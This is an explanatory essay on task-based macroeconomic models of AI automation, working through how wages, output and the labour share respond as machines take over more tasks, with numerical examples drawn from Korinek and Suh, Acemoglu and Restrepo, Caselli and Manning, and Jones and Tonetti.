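# Macroeconomic models of labour markets after advanced AI automates most work: how they are built and what they can credibly show

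## The parts of a macroeconomic model of automation

A macroeconomic model is a set of equations that describes what a whole economy produces, who or what does the work, and who receives the income. Economists have used such models to study automation for decades. More recently, some have modelled an extreme case in which artificial intelligence (AI) can do most or all of the work that people now do for pay. The most extreme version assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in these models means technology that makes it possible to do every economically valuable task without human labour. Economists use the models to work out what would then happen to wages, employment and the labour share, which is the part of national income that workers receive. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software and compute (the stock of computing resources that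 runs AI).

No country has ever automated most of its work, so economists have no past cases to study. Instead, they assume how far automation goes and derive the consequences. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do this for the United States up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which shares its name with the AI company Anthropic. They present scenarios in which output in 2030 is 1.6 to 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and assign no probability to any of them. The scenarios all use the same equations, most of which are older than today's AI, and differ only in their assumed inputs.

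### Why economists model tasks and not jobs

Economists long studied automation with a production function in which capital and one or two kinds of labour each had a fixed role, and new technology could only make one of them more productive. Autor (2013) objected in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* that this merges the question of which inputs a firm uses with the question of what those inputs do. A function with fixed roles cannot represent technology that takes over some of a worker's tasks and makes the worker more productive at others. At airports, for example, check-in machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats from gate agents, while computers helped the agents find stranded passengers another flight more quickly.

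How a model represents technology also settles some questions in advance. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) points out that in the older models, technology that makes skilled workers more productive always raises the real wages of unskilled workers too, even as inequality grows. Yet the real wages of less-educated Americans stagnated or fell over several decades. In a standard production function with only capital and labour, better machines likewise always raise the wage. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) therefore argues for describing automation as machines replacing people in particular tasks, which allows wages to either rise or fall.

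A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, that a person or a machine can do. A job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the 2026 working paper, uses the example of a nurse. AI may chart a patient's vital signs on its own and help the nurse draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe the patient. The job still exists with a different mix of tasks, and a model that counted only jobs would not show the difference.

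Task changes within occupations can be large. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, matched descriptions of American job requirements with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. Their model could explain 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same.

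### From Zeira's machines to new tasks

The economist David Champernowne sketched a task model in 1961, but the current line of work starts with Zeira (1998), *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, which tried to explain why some countries stay so much richer than others. In Zeira's model, inventors find machines that save labour but need more capital, and only producers in highly productive countries adopt them. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) describes two lasting results of this work. Producers buy a machine only if wages are high enough to make it worthwhile, and workers in the remaining tasks gain because they now work alongside more capital. The paper also lists two ways the 1998 model fails to fit the historical record. The labour share drifts to zero, and output cannot grow by more than growth in labour and capital explains.

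Autor and his co-authors classed a task as routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They counted driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as nonroutine. Machines now do both, so their list is out of date, but their method still applies. They broke work into tasks and then looked at which ones a machine could do, and at what price.

*The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), the working version of a 2018 theory article, showed how a model could keep the labour share from vanishing. In its model, firms automate old tasks while new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. If the two processes keep pace, the labour share can stay stable through any amount of automation. The economist Wassily Leontief had compared workers to the horses that engines made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo answered that people, unlike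 horses, are better than machines at new and complex work. That assumption is reasonable for the railway age but in doubt for AGI, which by definition could do the new tasks too. Even in their model, firms end up automating everything if capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run.

### How tasks, costs and prices fit together

Start with output. Economists usually combine tasks with a constant-elasticity production function, here in the form that Korinek and his co-authors use:

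Y = ( Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and ωᵢ is the task's share of spending in the starting year. The sum runs over all tasks. The parameter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution across tasks: how readily the economy replaces a task that has become dearer with other tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 percent of all spending and its cost then halves relative to the average price of output. Everything depends on σ:

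| σ | Use of the task per unit of output | Its share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | unchanged | 10 percent |
| 0.5 | up 41 percent | 14 percent |
| 1 | doubles | 20 percent |
| 2 | four times as much | 40 percent |

When σ is near zero, production works like a fixed recipe, in which cheaper flour does not change the number of eggs needed. Tasks with σ below 1 are gross complements, which means that more of one raises the share of spending that goes to the others. So if AI makes some tasks very cheap, a larger share of spending goes to the tasks AI does not do, which benefits workers as long as people do those tasks. When σ is above 1, the share going to the cheaper tasks rises instead.

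Korinek and colleagues set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5, though they note that estimates range from below 1 to above it. Nakamura and Zeira need a value above 1, more because of how their model is set up than because of data. In their model, new tasks increase the total number of tasks, and when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, no producer gains by adding one. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, each new task replaces an old one, so the number of tasks stays fixed and σ can take any value.

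The next part of the model assigns each task to labour or capital. Within a single task, the two are perfect substitutes, and the firm picks the cheaper. A worker on $40 an hour who reviews two contracts an hour costs $20 per contract. A computer system that rents for $90 an hour and reviews six costs $15 per contract, so the firm uses the system. At a wage of $25, the worker would cost $12.50 per contract and the firm would use the worker, although the technology is the same. Autor reports that Nissan used robots heavily in its Japanese car plants but far more sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. If all tasks are ranked by how good machines are at them relative to people, machines do the tasks above some cut-off and people do the rest.

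The model has to solve for the wage, the rental rate (what a unit of capital earns per year before depreciation) and the cut-off together, because each affects the others. When firms automate a batch of tasks, they want more capital and fewer workers at the old prices. This raises the rental rate and puts downward pressure on the wage until firms again want exactly the labour and capital that exist. The new prices may then move the cut-off, because more expensive machines and cheaper workers reduce the gain from automating the marginal task.

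### Displacement, the productivity effect and reinstatement

Displacement is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines, as when a check-in machine prints the boarding pass. The productivity effect raises demand for the work that people still do, because automation lowers costs and the economy produces more. In Anthropic's example, if AI speeds up designs and permits, more construction projects go ahead and demand for builders rises. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the term reinstatement for the creation of new tasks for workers, such as monitoring patients remotely, which no nurse did thirty years ago.

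A simple example shows how displacement and the productivity effect push wages in opposite directions. Suppose σ equals 1, a machine can do exactly as much of any automated task as a worker could, and the number of machines is fixed. The labour share then equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose automation rises from 40 to 50 percent of tasks. With two machines per worker, output rises by about 9 percent and the wage falls by about 9 percent. With ten machines per worker, output rises by 28 percent and the wage rises by 7 percent. Displacement is the same in both economies, but machines are cheaper where they are plentiful, so automating each task saves enough money to raise the wage.

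People often describe both better tools and new tasks as technology that "augments" workers, but the two can affect wages differently. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling. If customers do not want many more holes, firms need fewer hours of drilling, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that the drillers' wages can fall. In their model, new tasks for workers always raise wages and the labour share.

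The evidence for displacement is fairly good. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2024) reviewed the empirical research and found wide qualitative support for it. *Tasks at work*, by Acemoglu and co-authors, compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell by about 8 percent. A comparison between groups cannot detect a productivity gain that raised everyone's pay, so the 12 percent is not an estimate of how much poorer automation made anyone. The data also come from years when no group faced machines that could do everything.

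### What AI can do, what firms use it for, and which jobs go

A task that AI could do, a task that firms have handed to AI, and a job that has disappeared can be very different things, though public debate tends to conflate them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a task "technologically automated" once capital can do it, and in their model firms then decide whether to use capital based on cost. So if firms already leave some feasible automation unused because workers are cheaper, a further invention of the same kind changes neither output nor wages.

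Korinek and colleagues divide work more finely, separating a task from its instances, the single occasions on which someone performs it. One law firm may review a contract with AI while another does not. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages. Firms use it on 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, or 12 percent of all instances, and in some of these a worker still does the work with AI's help. Employment in the cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) ends up about 4 percent lower, so treating the share of tasks AI affects as the share of jobs lost would greatly overstate the losses in this scenario.

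Some models cannot show the last of these gaps. Nakamura and Zeira treat each task as a job, so automating the task eliminates the job by definition. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because a taxi driver also takes bookings and collects fares, and could go on doing both if the car drove itself.

### The wage identity

The labour share is the total wage bill divided by total output. Rearranging that definition gives

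average wage = output per worker × labour share

The wage equals output per worker times the labour share. This is an accounting identity, so it holds in every model with one wage, at every date, whatever the technology. If output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 60 percent, the wage is 60. If output per worker then doubles to 200 while the labour share drops to 40 percent, the wage rises by a third to 80, and capital income per worker triples from 40 to 120. Workers are better off but have fallen far behind the owners of capital, and reporting only one of these facts would mislead. The wage would fall in this example only if the labour share dropped below 30 percent.

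Economists usually write the identity in logarithms when they study changes over time, because the terms then add up. The change in the log wage equals the change in log output per worker plus the change in the log labour share. Here that is 0.69 minus 0.41, or about 0.29, the logarithm of four-thirds.

The identity is also a quick check on published results. In the most extreme of the 2026 scenarios, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share is 45 percent instead of 60. Multiplying output by the labour share shows that total labour income hardly changes, which is what Anthropic reports. But the identity cannot explain why the labour share fell, and an average wage can hide large losses for one group if another group gains.

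### The standard simplifications

Most of these models make the same few assumptions about markets. Firms compete, so none can keep its price above its cost, which rules out a handful of AI suppliers collecting monopoly profits. Returns to scale are constant, so doubling labour and capital doubles output, which rules out economies of scale and shortages of a third input such as land. Under these two assumptions, wages and payments to capital use up all of output, so the labour and capital shares add up to one. Workers earn their marginal product, the output the firm would lose if one of them left, which rules out unions, minimum-wage laws or powerful employers pushing pay away from that level. In the basic version, wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it, so there is no unemployment.

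Economists drop these assumptions one at a time to see which results depend on them, and the results can change a good deal. Under perfect competition, for example, firms automate a task only when doing so saves the economy real resources. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that this no longer holds when something keeps the wage above the value of the worker's time in its next-best use. Suppose the wage is $20 an hour, the worker's time is worth $12 elsewhere, and a machine does the same work for $15. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but the economy loses $3 an hour because it spends $15 to free up labour worth $12.

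## Partial and complete automation: when wages rise and when they collapse

In a task model, wages can keep rising as the share of tasks that machines can do goes from 50 to 90 or even 99 percent, and then collapse when machines can do all of them. Wages can also collapse earlier if automation spreads faster than the economy builds capital. A simplified version of the model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), with invented numbers, shows both outcomes.

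### A small economy worked in full

The economy has many tasks of equal weight, an elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ) of 0.5, one unit of labour and K units of capital. Machines can do a share b of the tasks as well as people can, and only people can do the rest.

As long as machines are cheaper than people, capital does every task it can. With n tasks, each has a weight of 1/n, and each of the bn automatable tasks gets K/(bn) units of capital. When σ is 0.5, the production function divides the squared weight of each task by the amount of it that gets done, and output is one over the sum. The automatable tasks add bn × (1/n²) ÷ (K/bn) to that sum, which is b²/K. By the same steps, the other tasks add (1 − b)². So output is

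Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²)

The wage w and the rental rate R are the marginal products of labour and capital. Differentiating gives

w = Y² (1 − b)²  and  R = Y² b² / K²

Machines stay cheaper than people until b reaches K/(K + 1). Past that point, there is too little capital to cover all the automatable tasks as well as labour covers the others, so some people work on automatable tasks too. A unit of labour and a unit of capital are then interchangeable. Each earns 1, and output is K + 1. With 16 units of capital, the results are:

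| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Rental rate | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.76 | 3.54 | 0.01 | 94 percent |
| 80 percent | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0.39 | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | 16.5 | 2.72 | 0.86 | 16 percent |
| 94 to 100 percent | 17 | 1 | 1 | 6 percent |

The wage rises and then falls as automation spreads. It equals (Y/ℓ)², where ℓ = 1/(1 − b) is the amount of labour in each remaining human task, compared with an economy without automation. The productivity effect raises Y, while displacement raises ℓ by crowding workers into fewer tasks. As the automated share of tasks rises from 50 to 80 percent, output grows 3.3-fold and labour per remaining task 2.5-fold, so the wage rises. From 80 to 90 percent, output grows by only a third while labour per remaining task doubles, so the wage falls by more than half.

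The last stretch of automation, from 90 to 94 percent, is the worst for workers. Output rises by 3 percent while the wage falls by 63 percent. At 94 percent, a machine costs as much as a person, so replacing people with machines no longer saves money.

The wage peaks where b = 1 − 1/√(K + 1), so an economy with less capital reaches the peak at a lower b: 55 percent with 4 units of capital, compared with 76 percent with 16. With K = 4, raising b from 50 to 80 percent cuts the wage from 2.56 to 1, although output rises from 3.2 to 5. With K = 16, the same increase in b raises the wage by three-quarters.

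### Why the last human tasks matter so much

With K at 16, the wage is already down to 1 at 94 percent, and automating the remaining 6 percent changes nothing. The difference between nearly complete and complete automation appears when capital grows. The table shows the wage for different amounts of capital:

| Capital | 90 percent | 99 percent | 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.72 | 1 | 1 |
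| 100 | 30.5 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 98.4 | 2,551 | 1 |
| no limit | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |

If people are still needed for 1 percent of tasks, more capital makes those tasks more valuable, and the wage can reach 10,000. If machines can do everything, more capital raises output but not the wage. A worker then adds as much output as one more machine would, which here equals what a worker produced without machines.

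Competition ties the wage and the rental rate together. A firm's cost of making one unit of output must equal its price, which is 1, and in this economy that condition is

b√R + (1 − b)√w = 1

For a given b, a lower rental rate R means a higher wage. When b is 80 percent, for example, the wage is 6.25 if the rental rate is 0.39 and 9 if it is 0.25. Korinek and Suh call the set of possible pairs of wage and rental rate the factor price frontier. More automation raises the highest wage on the frontier. But when b reaches 1, the wage drops out of the equation and R has to be 1 however much capital there is.

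### Bounded and unbounded task complexity

Whether an economy ever reaches b = 1 depends on what human work consists of. Korinek and Suh break work into very small "atomistic" tasks, such as preparing slides, making sense of students' questions and reading their faces when teaching economics. They rank these tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level grows exponentially, in line with computing power.

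They leave out the new tasks that kept the labour share stable in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, because they think a new job such as writing prompts for AI systems only recombines things people could already do, such as reading a text and judging it. If that is right, new jobs cannot protect workers from a technology that can do all the things those jobs combine.

The key assumption is how tasks are distributed by complexity. In the bounded case, the human brain's limited computing capacity caps the complexity of the tasks people can do, so machines reach b = 1 on a definite date. In the unbounded case, the distribution has an endless tail (a Pareto distribution), so machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year but never all of them. The tail could also represent jobs that society reserves for people, such as judge or priest.

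Korinek and Suh did not estimate either distribution from data. The brain's finite capacity is a reason to think task complexity is bounded, but it does not show how far away the bound is or how many tasks lie close to it.

### The race between automation and capital accumulation

In the small economy, labour stays scarce only while the share of tasks reserved for people is above 1/(K + 1), where K is capital. If capital grows by 18 percent a year, this threshold eventually falls at about the same rate. In the unbounded case, wages therefore depend on whether capital grows faster than the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks.

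Korinek and Suh derive how wages behave in the long run at each speed of automation. With the parameter values from their simulations, capital grows by 18 percent a year once machines do nearly everything. If the human share of tasks then shrinks by up to 9 percent a year, each additional percentage point of shrinkage raises annual wage growth by 2 percentage points. Between 9 and 18 percent, capital limits wage growth, and faster automation slows it. Wages grow by 12 percent a year when the human share shrinks by 12 percent, but by only 6 percent when it shrinks by 15 percent. Above 18 percent, the wage collapses to the rental rate of capital and stays there.

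The paper mistakenly gives the long-run labour share in the middle range as one. If wages grow by 12 percent a year and output by 18 percent, the labour share must fall towards zero. The algebra in the paper's appendix also supports this. Workers in this range still get richer indefinitely because their wages keep growing.

These speed limits look high because the model's households end up saving 56 percent of output. If they saved 30 percent, the same formulas imply that wage growth would start to slow at a speed of 2.5 percent a year and wages would collapse at 5 percent.

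Korinek and Suh also simulated four paths, two of them based on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away:

| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | What happens to output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 percent a year, without end | Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages nearly keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | Gone in 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; output growth reaches 18 percent a year |
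| Aggressive AGI | Gone in 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

All four start with machines doing 60.8 percent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital, which gives a labour share of 66 percent. Households discount the future at 4 percent a year and have a risk-aversion parameter of 2. Capital depreciates by 10 percent a year, and σ is again 0.5. The productivity level, A, is 0.5, so a unit of capital or labour produces half a unit of output a year once labour is no longer scarce. These values imply a starting wage of about 1.40, so a collapse to 0.5 would cut it by almost two-thirds.

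In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages collapse even though machines never take over every task. At first, there is too little capital for all the tasks it can do. Once enough capital accumulates, the remaining human tasks become valuable again. A wage collapse would therefore not prove that human work had permanently lost its value.

The 18 percent growth rate deserves less weight because it depends on A, the productivity of capital in an economy that can run without labour, which nobody has observed. The model calculates growth as (A minus the discount rate minus depreciation) divided by the risk-aversion parameter, or (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2. With A at 0.2, growth would be 3 percent.

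Korinek and Suh also asked what a government could gain by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding automation back in year 14. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. Output would be only slightly lower at first, but eventually the economy would lose almost everything it could have produced.

### Scarce resources and automated research

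In the model so far, capital could grow without limit. Korinek and Suh then add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it 10 percent of income. Under the slow automation of the business-as-usual scenario, wages now peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

The reason is that each further unit of capital has less of the resource to work with, so its return falls and households eventually stop adding to it. Automation continues and at some point overtakes the capital stock, even if human tasks never run out. The wage then settles at the discount rate plus depreciation, which is 0.14 with the parameters above, compared with 0.5 in the earlier collapse.

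Automating research has the opposite effect on wages. Here research raises the productivity level A, and machines can take over research tasks. After a wage collapse the wage equals A, so anything that raises A raises pay, even as the labour share falls.

If machines can do enough of the work in both production and research, growth feeds on itself. More output allows more investment in capital, which does more research, which raises output again. This happens when the automated share of research tasks exceeds (1 − Φ)(1 − θ), where Φ is the automated share of production tasks and θ measures how much existing knowledge helps with new discoveries. If θ is zero and machines can do half of production, they must also be able to do more than half of research. If past discoveries make new ones much harder, with θ at −2, and machines can do 80 percent of production, they must be able to do more than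 60 percent of research.

Past this threshold, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, which is impossible in a real economy. The proof also sets σ at 1 instead of 0.5, so a shortage of any one task holds back growth less. Korinek and Suh expect that fixed resources would eventually limit both production and research, but they did not combine the two extensions in one model, so their paper does not show whether scarce resources or faster research would matter more for wages.

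### A theorem under which wages cannot fall

Other economists have a proof that seems to rule out these collapses. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that new technology raises the average wage under conditions they consider plausible. The earlier discussion paper, Caselli and Manning (2017), sets the conditions out one at a time:

1. New technology lets firms produce more from the same inputs, or at least no less. Hardly anyone would dispute this.
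2. Returns to scale are constant, and labour is the only input in fixed supply. If robots needed a rare mineral, the owners of the mineral could take the gains instead, much as in Korinek and Suh's version with a scarce resource.
3. Markets are competitive. A constant mark-up of prices over costs would not change the result, but technology that raised mark-ups could lower wages.
4. The interest rate stays the same. In effect, savers provide as much capital as firms want at the going rate.
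5. Machines, buildings and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In most data they have become cheaper.

The proof is short when there is one good and one type of worker. Workers receive whatever output is left after firms have paid for capital, so

wL = Y − (r + δ)K

where L is the amount of labour, r the interest rate and δ the rate of depreciation. Suppose a new technology raises output. Firms may respond by adding capital, but each extra unit costs exactly what it adds to output, so it takes nothing from workers. The owners of existing capital gain nothing either, because the interest rate has not changed. The whole gain must go to workers. It does not matter whether the technology replaces workers or helps them.

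The small economy gives the same result if the rental rate stays at 0.25 and capital adjusts to whatever amount firms want at that price:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Capital income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 80 percent | 24 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 99 | 55 | 24.75 | 30.25 |
| 99 percent | 9,999 | 5,050 | 2,500 | 2,550 |

The wage now rises throughout, without the earlier hump. The labour share still falls from 75 percent to just over 50 percent, which is consistent with the theorem. With several types of worker, the theorem is also consistent with large wage losses for some of them, as long as the average wage rises.

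Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces this result to Herbert Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Simon noted one exception. Real wages might fall if a technology needed so much more capital that capital became scarce and interest rates rose.

### How complete automation breaks the theorem

When 99 percent of tasks are automated, the rental rate of capital can stay at 0.25 because of diminishing returns. People are still the scarce input in the last 1 percent of tasks, so each machine firms add is worth less than the one before. Capital grows until its return falls back to the old level.

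When machines can do everything, saving can no longer bring the rental rate back to 0.25. Output is K + 1, so the ten-thousandth machine adds as much as the first, and the rental rate stays at 1. The fourth premise therefore fails, and the wage falls to 1. *Transformative AI*, Korinek's 2026 keynote at the Bank of England, gives the new interest rate as A − δ. With the parameters from the 2024 simulations, that is 40 percent, compared with about 6 percent at the start.

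Caselli and Manning noted this exception themselves, writing that labour would no longer be a fixed factor if robots became identical to people. In their framework, wages and prices would then both fall to zero, which they describe as total abundance. But their method compares steady states, and they said this case would require a model of the transition.

Korinek and Suh build such a model, and one of their results connects the two papers. They prove that the wage always lies between two paths, whatever households' saving preferences. The lower path holds capital fixed, which produces the hump in the small economy. On the upper path, capital adjusts instantly and its return stays constant, as in Caselli and Manning's theorem. The two paths meet only when labour is no longer scarce on either, which complete automation guarantees.

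So the theorem is consistent with the wage collapse. It is a good reason to doubt that average wages must fall under partial automation over several decades. It is of little use for predicting wages after AGI, because AGI removes one of its premises. It is also only limited reassurance about wages in a fast transition, when capital has no time to adjust.

### When capital grows slowly

The capital supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the capital stock for each 1 percent rise in the rental rate. It is zero if capital is fixed, and Caselli and Manning's theorem assumes that it is infinite.

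Suppose the small economy starts at 50 percent automation with 3 units of capital, a rental rate of 0.25 and a wage of 2.25. Machines then become able to do 80 percent of tasks. The outcome depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Capital supply elasticity | Capital | Rental rate | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.86 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 0.68 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 0.50 | 4.67 |
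| infinite | 24 | 0.25 | 9 |

Workers lose if the elasticity is below about 0.74 and gain if it is above. When the elasticity is low, firms bid up the rental rate of scarce machines, which sends much of the gain from automation to people who already own capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) likewise found in *The Race between Man and Machine* that automation may lower wages when the capital stock is fixed.

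Economists disagree about how likely a rising interest rate is in the long run. In 2017, Caselli and Manning called it a hypothetical possibility. In most standard models, the interest rate depends on growth and on people's patience, and they saw no particular reason for technology to make people less patient. The economist Ben Moll replied in a comment on the Digitopoly post that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo were working on a model in which the theorem fails because the supply of capital is less elastic.

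In the 2018 slides *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, Manning accepts that a less elastic supply of capital could lower wages, but points out that the problem would then be too little investment, not too much. In the table, anything that makes capital easier to build therefore helps workers, even though that capital consists of the machines that replace them.

A low elasticity is more plausible over a few years, because chip factories, power plants and data centres take time to build. Korinek and Suh model a case in which a batch of tasks suddenly becomes automatable but needs compute that does not exist yet. At first people keep doing the tasks. As firms install compute, it competes with those workers and the wage falls. Once compute has replaced all of them, adding more raises the wage again, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. A fall in wages during a building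 boom could therefore be temporary, though Korinek and Suh add that the adjustment may take a long time.

### So-so automation

Wages can also fall sooner if machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, which economists call "so-so" automation. These machines displace as many workers as better ones would, but their productivity effect is small.

In the small economy with 4 units of capital and 50 percent automation, output is 3.2 and the wage is 2.56. Machines then become able to do another 10 percent of tasks. If they do these tasks as well as people, output rises to 4 and the wage does not change, because the gain in productivity exactly offsets the displacement. If the new machines are worse, and it takes four units of capital to do the work of one unit of labour, firms still buy them because they cost less than workers. But output rises only to 3.54, and the wage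 falls to 2.00.

While automation is partial, a technology that cuts costs sharply may harm workers less than one that barely cuts them. A system that does a task at a tenth of the old cost frees up resources and raises demand for other work. A system that saves a company 5 percent on customer service displaces just as many people but frees up far fewer resources. This reasoning fails near complete automation, because little other work is left for people to do.

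### Putting AI and labour into one production function

Some economists skip tasks and put AI capital directly into an economy-wide production function alongside labour. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, does this in a model of how AI and longer lives affect the economy. Output depends on ordinary capital k, hours of work h, and AI capital a with productivity φ:

Y = k^α · [h^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

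The parameter α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, here 0.33. The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/s, where s is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital. This elasticity differs from σ, which measures substitution between tasks.

More AI capital changes both parts of the wage identity, output per worker and the labour share. Yango shows that, with hours and ordinary capital held constant, a 1 percent increase in AI capital changes the wage by (1 − α − ρ) percent times AI's share of the income that labour and AI earn together. The wage therefore falls only if s is above 1/α, or about 3.03, while the labour share falls if s is above 1. If s is between 1 and 3.03, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output.

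Yango sets s, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, at 2, where AI earns about 21 percent of their joint income. A 10 percent increase in AI capital then raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, and lowers the labour share by about 1 percent. Yango considers a fall in wages implausible because most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are between 0.4 and 0.7, and even high ones reach only about 1.3.

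This approach is simpler and produces a clear threshold that economists can compare with data. But it treats progress in AI as more or better machines of the same kind. In the small task economy, adding machines also raises the wage while labour is scarce. The wage falls there because machines become able to do new tasks, which raises b. Yango's function has no counterpart to b, so a modeller could only represent that change by raising s or altering the function.

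The estimates behind Yango's choice have the same limitation, because they come from economies in which machines could do only part of the work. With 16 units of capital in the task economy, labour and capital are poor substitutes at 80 percent automation and perfect substitutes at 95 percent, although σ is 0.5 throughout. An economist who measured the elasticity at 80 percent would find 0.5 and could easily conclude that wages would not collapse.

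## Bottleneck tasks and the size of the output gain

Output in the small task economy cannot exceed 100 while people still do 10 percent of the tasks, even if the economy builds up unlimited capital and has perfect machines for the other 90 percent. A task is a bottleneck if its supply or price must grow without limit for output to do so. When σ (the elasticity of substitution across tasks) is below 1, every task is a bottleneck. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do extremely fast, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

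Some economists conclude from this that AI will raise growth slowly, while others have models in which growth explodes within a few years. Both kinds of model can include bottlenecks, but they differ mainly in how soon machines can work without people, particularly in research.

### The ceiling on output

In an economy with one unit of labour, no capital and n tasks of equal weight, each task gets 1/n units of labour. With σ at 0.5, output is again one divided by a sum. Each task adds (1/n²) ÷ (1/n), or 1/n, to that sum, so the n tasks add up to 1 and output is 1.

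Now suppose a technology makes a share s of the tasks free. Firms can have unlimited amounts of these tasks, which therefore add nothing to the sum. The workers who did them move to the other (1 − s)n tasks, and each of those now gets 1/((1 − s)n) units of labour and adds (1 − s)/n. Together they add (1 − s)², so output is

Y = 1/(1 − s)²

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, output rises 4-fold if half of all tasks become free and 100-fold if nine tenths do. These gains are upper limits, because no real technology makes a task entirely free. For any σ below 1, the upper limit is 1 divided by the share of tasks that are not free, raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), so a lower σ means a lower limit.

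Much of the gain comes from workers moving out of the automated tasks. If they stayed there with nothing to do, output would rise only by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 2 when s is a half and 10 when s is nine tenths.

The ceiling disappears once σ reaches 1. In the production function, the amount of each task has the exponent (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below 1, this exponent is negative, so a huge amount of one task contributes a term close to zero and the scarce tasks determine output. When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, and one abundant task can raise output without limit. The table shows output in an economy with two equally weighted tasks when only one of them becomes more plentiful:

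| Increase in one task | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million-fold | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| no limit | 2 | no limit | no limit |

Computing is the closest real case. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) cites Jones's point that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. That fits a σ below 1, at least for the tasks computers have done so far.

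### What free cognitive work would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the ceiling to today's economy to estimate how much GDP would rise if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. They put cognitive labour at a third of GDP. If machines did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 19 percent according to their formula, though their draft gives 18 percent.

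Jones also reaches 19 percent in a later article, but Conversable Economist describes that calculation as replacing half of all inputs instead of a third. With half replaced, the formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports from the Jones and Tonetti paper.

These gains are small partly because the displaced workers produce nothing and nobody builds more capital. The next table relaxes these two assumptions in turn. It keeps σ at 0.3, gives cognitive labour, other labour and capital a third of income each, and assumes that cognitive workers are as good at the other work as the people already doing it.

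| What adjusts | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | up 19 percent | up 78 percent for other workers, zero for cognitive workers |
| Displaced workers move to other tasks | up 48 percent | down 63 percent for everyone |
| Workers move and capital grows until its return is back at the old level | up 169 percent | up 169 percent for everyone |

In the second row, twice as many people share the same buildings and machines. Capital becomes the bottleneck, and its owners receive 83 percent of income. In the third row, the capital stock has to grow to 2.7 times its old size, which would take many years. So under these assumptions, 19 percent is a reasonable estimate of the first effect of free cognitive work, but not of its eventual effect.

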